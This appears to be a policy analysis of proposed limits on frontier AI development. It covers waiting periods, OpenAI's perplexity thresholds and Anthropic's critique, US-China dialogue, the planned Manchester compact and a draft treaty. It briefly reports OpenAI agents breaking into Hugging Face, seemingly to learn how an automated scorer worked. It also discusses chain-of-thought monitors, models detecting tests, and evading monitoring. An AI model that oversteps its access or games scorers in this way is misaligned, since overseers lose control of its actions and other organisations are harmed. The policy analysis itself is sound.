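There are other reasons to expect such limits to have less effect. A developer that already tests a model for two weeks before using it would lose no time from a 14-day wait. Safety research can produce techniques that also improve capability. A developer could also train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none advances the frontier.

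A wait would matter more if AI did most of the research, the situation Amodei designed it for. If each generation of models took only 30 days to develop, a developer could produce about twelve a year. A 90-day wait in which nearly everything stopped would reduce that to three, while a 14-day wait would still allow eight. Anthropic's voluntary version is therefore mostly practice, but the proposed legal one could slow runaway AI development, provided the new models really were idle.

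Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone. One would expect this from a company that would accept a long wait if its rivals had to accept the same, though a critic could call it inconsistent.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

Both the waiting period and the capability thresholds require a way to tell when one model is significantly more capable than another. OpenAI's plan starts from that problem. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

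They propose two principles. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer could pass each capability threshold only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what the models are doing. Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. These monitors work only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing.

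Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes was harsher, calling the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a short comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026).

That is true of the current text, which would not have stopped any existing model. It is a little unfair to the idea, because a proposal to negotiate a number has to come before the number. Still, the proposal lacks the features that distinguished binding arrangements from symbolic ones in earlier cases. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc,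 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A common limit would be more credible if OpenAI dropped that clause from its framework.

### How perplexity measures a model

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, a score for how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. This is repeated for every token in a test text. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss.

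For example, if a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three places, the negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is about 1.03. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average, or about 2.8. This means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019. On 22 November its chief scientist published the figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, an enormous body of data, and that developers then harness that intelligence with other techniques. If so, a measure of prediction gives some indication of a model's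 general ability before anyone knows which tests to run.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

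The "typical" probability is a geometric mean, so it gives heavy weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probability. The bottom row shows where a model's typical probability for the correct token would be 50%.

OpenAI's models could reach a log-perplexity of 0.70 soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the recent one. The second line is based on only a few models released within a year, so the faster estimate is tentative.

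Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models approach 0.70, and models to detect more often that they are being tested or trained.

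He writes of the abilities he expects in that range, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, similarly remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A developer can therefore use perplexity to judge whether a model is a large step beyond the last one, but not whether it has become dangerous.

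### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

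The most serious is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares loss with an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

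GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. An honest developer can do this by accident, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second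 appears to have entered Pachocki's range.

Staff at OpenAI replied that this is easy to correct, and they are probably right, because one can divide by the number of characters instead. A harder problem is that each company measures its models on its own private code. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. A common limit would need a shared test text that no developer had trained on and that someone outside the companies kept secret.

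His remaining objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high scores. "That may be a more dangerous path", he warns. The July break-in gives this some support, since the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automatic scorer worked.

Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to reduce to a number that two competitors would accept, and the company being measured would usually know most about them. He also wants evaluators embedded in the companies to check the figures. The Rupture Brief observes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes this proposal.

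### Whether a cap on perplexity would slow progress

A chart from OpenAI gives some idea of what a cap on pretraining would have done. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training, so a cap at GPT-4's level would have permitted most of it if developers had adopted one in 2023. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would matter more now than it would have then.

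In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would remove. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of the base model behind each, correcting for differences in how the models divide text. He then fitted a line that predicts a model's score on a capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. A cap would therefore remove about half of the progress, with a plausible range from a quarter to two-thirds.

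Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could achieve, since capped developers would work harder on everything it left out. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading private models. But halving the speed would be a large effect compared with anything developers have accepted so far, and he notes it might even be the right amount. One worry about OpenAI's chart is that it is based on tests with code, which recent models see more of in training, but Ivanov's results were much the same on code and on ordinary web text.

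Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A METR colleague, speaking personally, thought it much better than computing power alone, because a good deal of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently. A cap on perplexity would cover those efficiency gains where they show up in pretraining.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks restricting the models is the wrong approach. A developer could deliberately raise a model's perplexity while losing little of the ability it cares about. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. Stein-Perlman worries more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force. A developer that later left the agreement, or a rival that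 stole the methods, could then advance suddenly. He would rather cap the computing power available for research or require a delay before deployment.

Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. He would first stop all training until developers agree on rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject that proposal. In an interview MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, Pachocki said "we must establish a stopping point", meaning a ceiling for future models. Neither company has yet given a number at which it would stop.

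## Agreements between governments, from Bletchley to the planned Manchester compact

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a stopping point, or Congress enacted one, it would not bind a developer in Beijing or Paris. Amodei's plan addresses that problem only in its last step, an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. Governments have negotiated over frontier AI since 2023 but have not yet agreed to limit what anyone may train or release.

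### What the summits put in writing

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 was the first joint text. The United States, China, Britain, the EU and about two dozen other countries agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm, intended or not. The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) reported that the signatories promised to support "internationally inclusive" research on the most advanced models and to work through existing bodies such as the United Nations. The text did not specify how they would cooperate. The organisers published it at the start of the summit, which suggested that governments had already agreed to as much as they were willing to.

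China's signature was the main achievement, but some delegates objected to it. Michael Kratsios, who had been Donald Trump's chief technology officer and later became his science adviser, told the Post it was a "huge mistake" to believe that China would do what it said.

Governments made a more specific promise at Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. China attended but did not sign. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

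| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Britain | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Main promise on frontier risks | Research and a shared understanding of the dangers | Develop common risk thresholds | General support for safe and trustworthy AI |

Of these three texts, only the Bletchley Declaration has the support of both the United States and China, and it requires very little of either. The summit's most lasting product is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which the attending governments commissioned.

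### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, but not another for over two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

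The United States and China agreed in writing to two things during Xi's visit to Washington that September: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement still uses "AI". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful when only one government describes what both agreed to.

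An incident channel could be valuable. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July rather than Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The channel also doesn't restrict any model.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what they reportedly agreed on AI comes from officials' remarks.

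| Point | Who stated it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments, in September | Written |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in September | Written |
| AI should always stay under human control | China, in November | Written, in China's own account |
| Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump, in November | Spoken, without details |
| Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, in November | Spoken, in a television interview |

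Bessent made the claim about military AI to CNBC the day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work. Its effect would depend largely on what "involved" means, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes is involved in some sense.

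In November 2024 Xi and President Biden set a better-documented precedent when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It covers far fewer decisions, but each government can cite it to the other. Neither agreement affects how a company develops a frontier model.

The US-China dialogue may also have trouble producing limits that constrain frontier development. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single US institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release, and China has a similar problem with overlapping agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the US delegation in the earlier talks focused on national security and managing risk, while China treated the dialogue more as a way to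 stabilise the wider relationship.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, made safety commitments in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised, among other things, to have staff responsible for safety, to red-team their models and to be open about what the models can do. Like the White House commitments of 2023, these commitments describe good practices but set no threshold at which a company has to stop.

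There is little public evidence on whether the companies complied, and nobody appears to have scored them as Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, which fits the promise of openness. But the Future of Life Institute found no safety framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu in mid-2026, though the Chinese commitments did not clearly require one. The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that safeguards are weak at at least one leading Chinese developer.

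Unlike American law, Chinese law has since August 2023 required companies to complete a security assessment and registration before offering many generative AI services to the public. The assessments mostly concern prohibited content, including political content, so they do little to prevent hacking or loss of control. But they show that the Chinese government can hold back a release when it wants to.

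Some Chinese and Western scientists have proposed much stricter limits together. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
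- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs. A country's developers would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that the country's regulations met a common standard. This would give governments some leverage over countries that refused to join. But no government has adopted the scheme. The line on cyberattacks has probably been crossed already, since OpenAI itself rates Astra's hacking abilities as critical.

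### Burnham's plan for Manchester

Britain now wants to broker a wider agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, began promoting the idea in September 2026. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Its leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which relays an article in The Economist.

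Burnham set out four principles to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the written version:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
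4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The prime minister was prompted partly by a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quotes the institute's warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute added that it was highly uncertain about this.

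The third principle has the most potential to change what developers do. Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the companies, as Anthropic's embedded evaluators do, but the written version omits this. When Byrne, a Labour MP, raised Anthropic's redaction of evidence from an outside evaluation, Burnham replied that even people at the companies were worried and thought governments should intervene, but he didn't say whether the compact would prevent such redactions.

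The principles contain no capability threshold, speed limit or power to stop a training run, despite the talk of a line in the sand. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and these could be more exact. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

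Britain is also seeking an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This weakens its position a little, because it will be asking other countries for independent checks while its own institute still needs a developer's consent to test a model.

The G20 is a reasonable place to seek an agreement. It includes the home governments of nearly all frontier developers, though not the United Arab Emirates. But it works by consensus, so any large member can block or weaken a text. The timetable is also slow compared with AI progress. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold between Burnham's statement and the Manchester summit.

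### A treaty with limits in it

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows what a binding international limit might look like. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft therefore aims to halt progress towards superintelligence rather than regulate its pace. Its drafters admit that they aren't policymakers and that the numbers in it are guesses.

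The limits depend on computing power:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The country reports the run in advance to a new international agency, which can refuse, monitor or pause it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the agency grants an exception |

Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations. The main ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so the treaty would stop all frontier training as companies now practise it. It would also ban or control research into more efficient training methods, since better methods would make any fixed ceiling less effective.

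Verification would start with the chips. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites. The agency would track new chips from the factory onwards. It could monitor declared sites with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and features built into the chips, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that a country had described it honestly. If someone presented credible evidence of a secret site, a majority of the agency's 15-member council could order an inspection, and the country would have to grant access within 24 hours.

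The drafters set the limit for clusters so low because a larger cluster could reach 10^24 operations quickly, at a price that many companies and almost any government could afford. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would need about five years, while a thousand would need about 29 days. At the draft's estimate of $500,000 for 16 chips, the larger cluster would cost roughly $31 million.

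Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Given credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could act first and have the council review the decision afterwards. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

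The draft asks members not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression. A non-member would not have agreed to this, and if it had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty against it could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The drafters accept this danger because they consider superintelligence at least as dangerous as nuclear war. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is much smaller should reject this part of the treaty even if they like the rest.

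### Cheating, open weights and national advantage

The most obvious objection to any such agreement is that countries would cheat. A thousand chips draw only about a megawatt of power, so satellites could easily miss them in an industrial area. The draft proposes tracking chips from the factory, because there are few factories to watch, but inspectors would first have to find the millions already sold. The treaty would probably catch a huge secret training run and miss some small ones. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model.

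Open-weight models are harder to control. No article of the draft requires anyone to delete published weights, and such a rule would be nearly impossible to enforce. Anyone with 16 H100s or fewer could keep running a downloaded model outside the monitored sites. They could also break the rules on further training, since 16 H100s would reach the 10^23 ceiling in about six months. An agreement made in 2027 could therefore restrict later models but would do little about those already released, which is an argument for agreeing sooner.

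Governments also fear losing an advantage. Berkowitz notes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. A freeze would leave American companies with the best existing models, so Beijing might see it as an attempt to keep China in second place, while Washington might see it as giving up a lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two governments were still arguing over AI chips and export controls in Shenzhen. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

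The two governments could be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, so good verification might be enough for them to cooperate. Their calls for human control of AI don't show whether they are in that situation.

The United States and China also disagree on where to negotiate. China's foreign ministry said the country wants the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

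Trump's position is less absolute than it sounds, since he has accepted a dialogue with China, an incident channel and a voluntary accord at home, and speaks of joint guardrails himself. Burnham seems to have noticed, because he told MPs he was borrowing "President Trump's phrase" when he called for them. Trump might well sign a compact of voluntary principles, but one that let foreign inspectors into American data centres has almost no chance while he is president.

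### Where limits have crossed borders

These agreements do reasonably well on the first steps of the five-step test. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and published the September agreement, and the safety report commissioned at Bletchley appeared. The British and American testing institutes later worked together, which is some evidence of changed practice. But both governments had announced their institutes before or during the summit, so the declaration had little to do with their creation. No developer has publicly cited an agreement between governments as its reason for delaying or stopping a model, so there is nothing to trace at the fifth step. The Manchester compact has no text yet, so it is too early to apply the test to it.

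Measures that one government imposed alone have had far more effect abroad. The US Commerce Department's letter cut off Fable 5 for users in every country. American export controls have also limited the computing power available to Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. China never accepted those controls, so they aren't a shared limit. They also give Beijing a reason to suspect that the next American proposal on AI safety is another way to hold it back.
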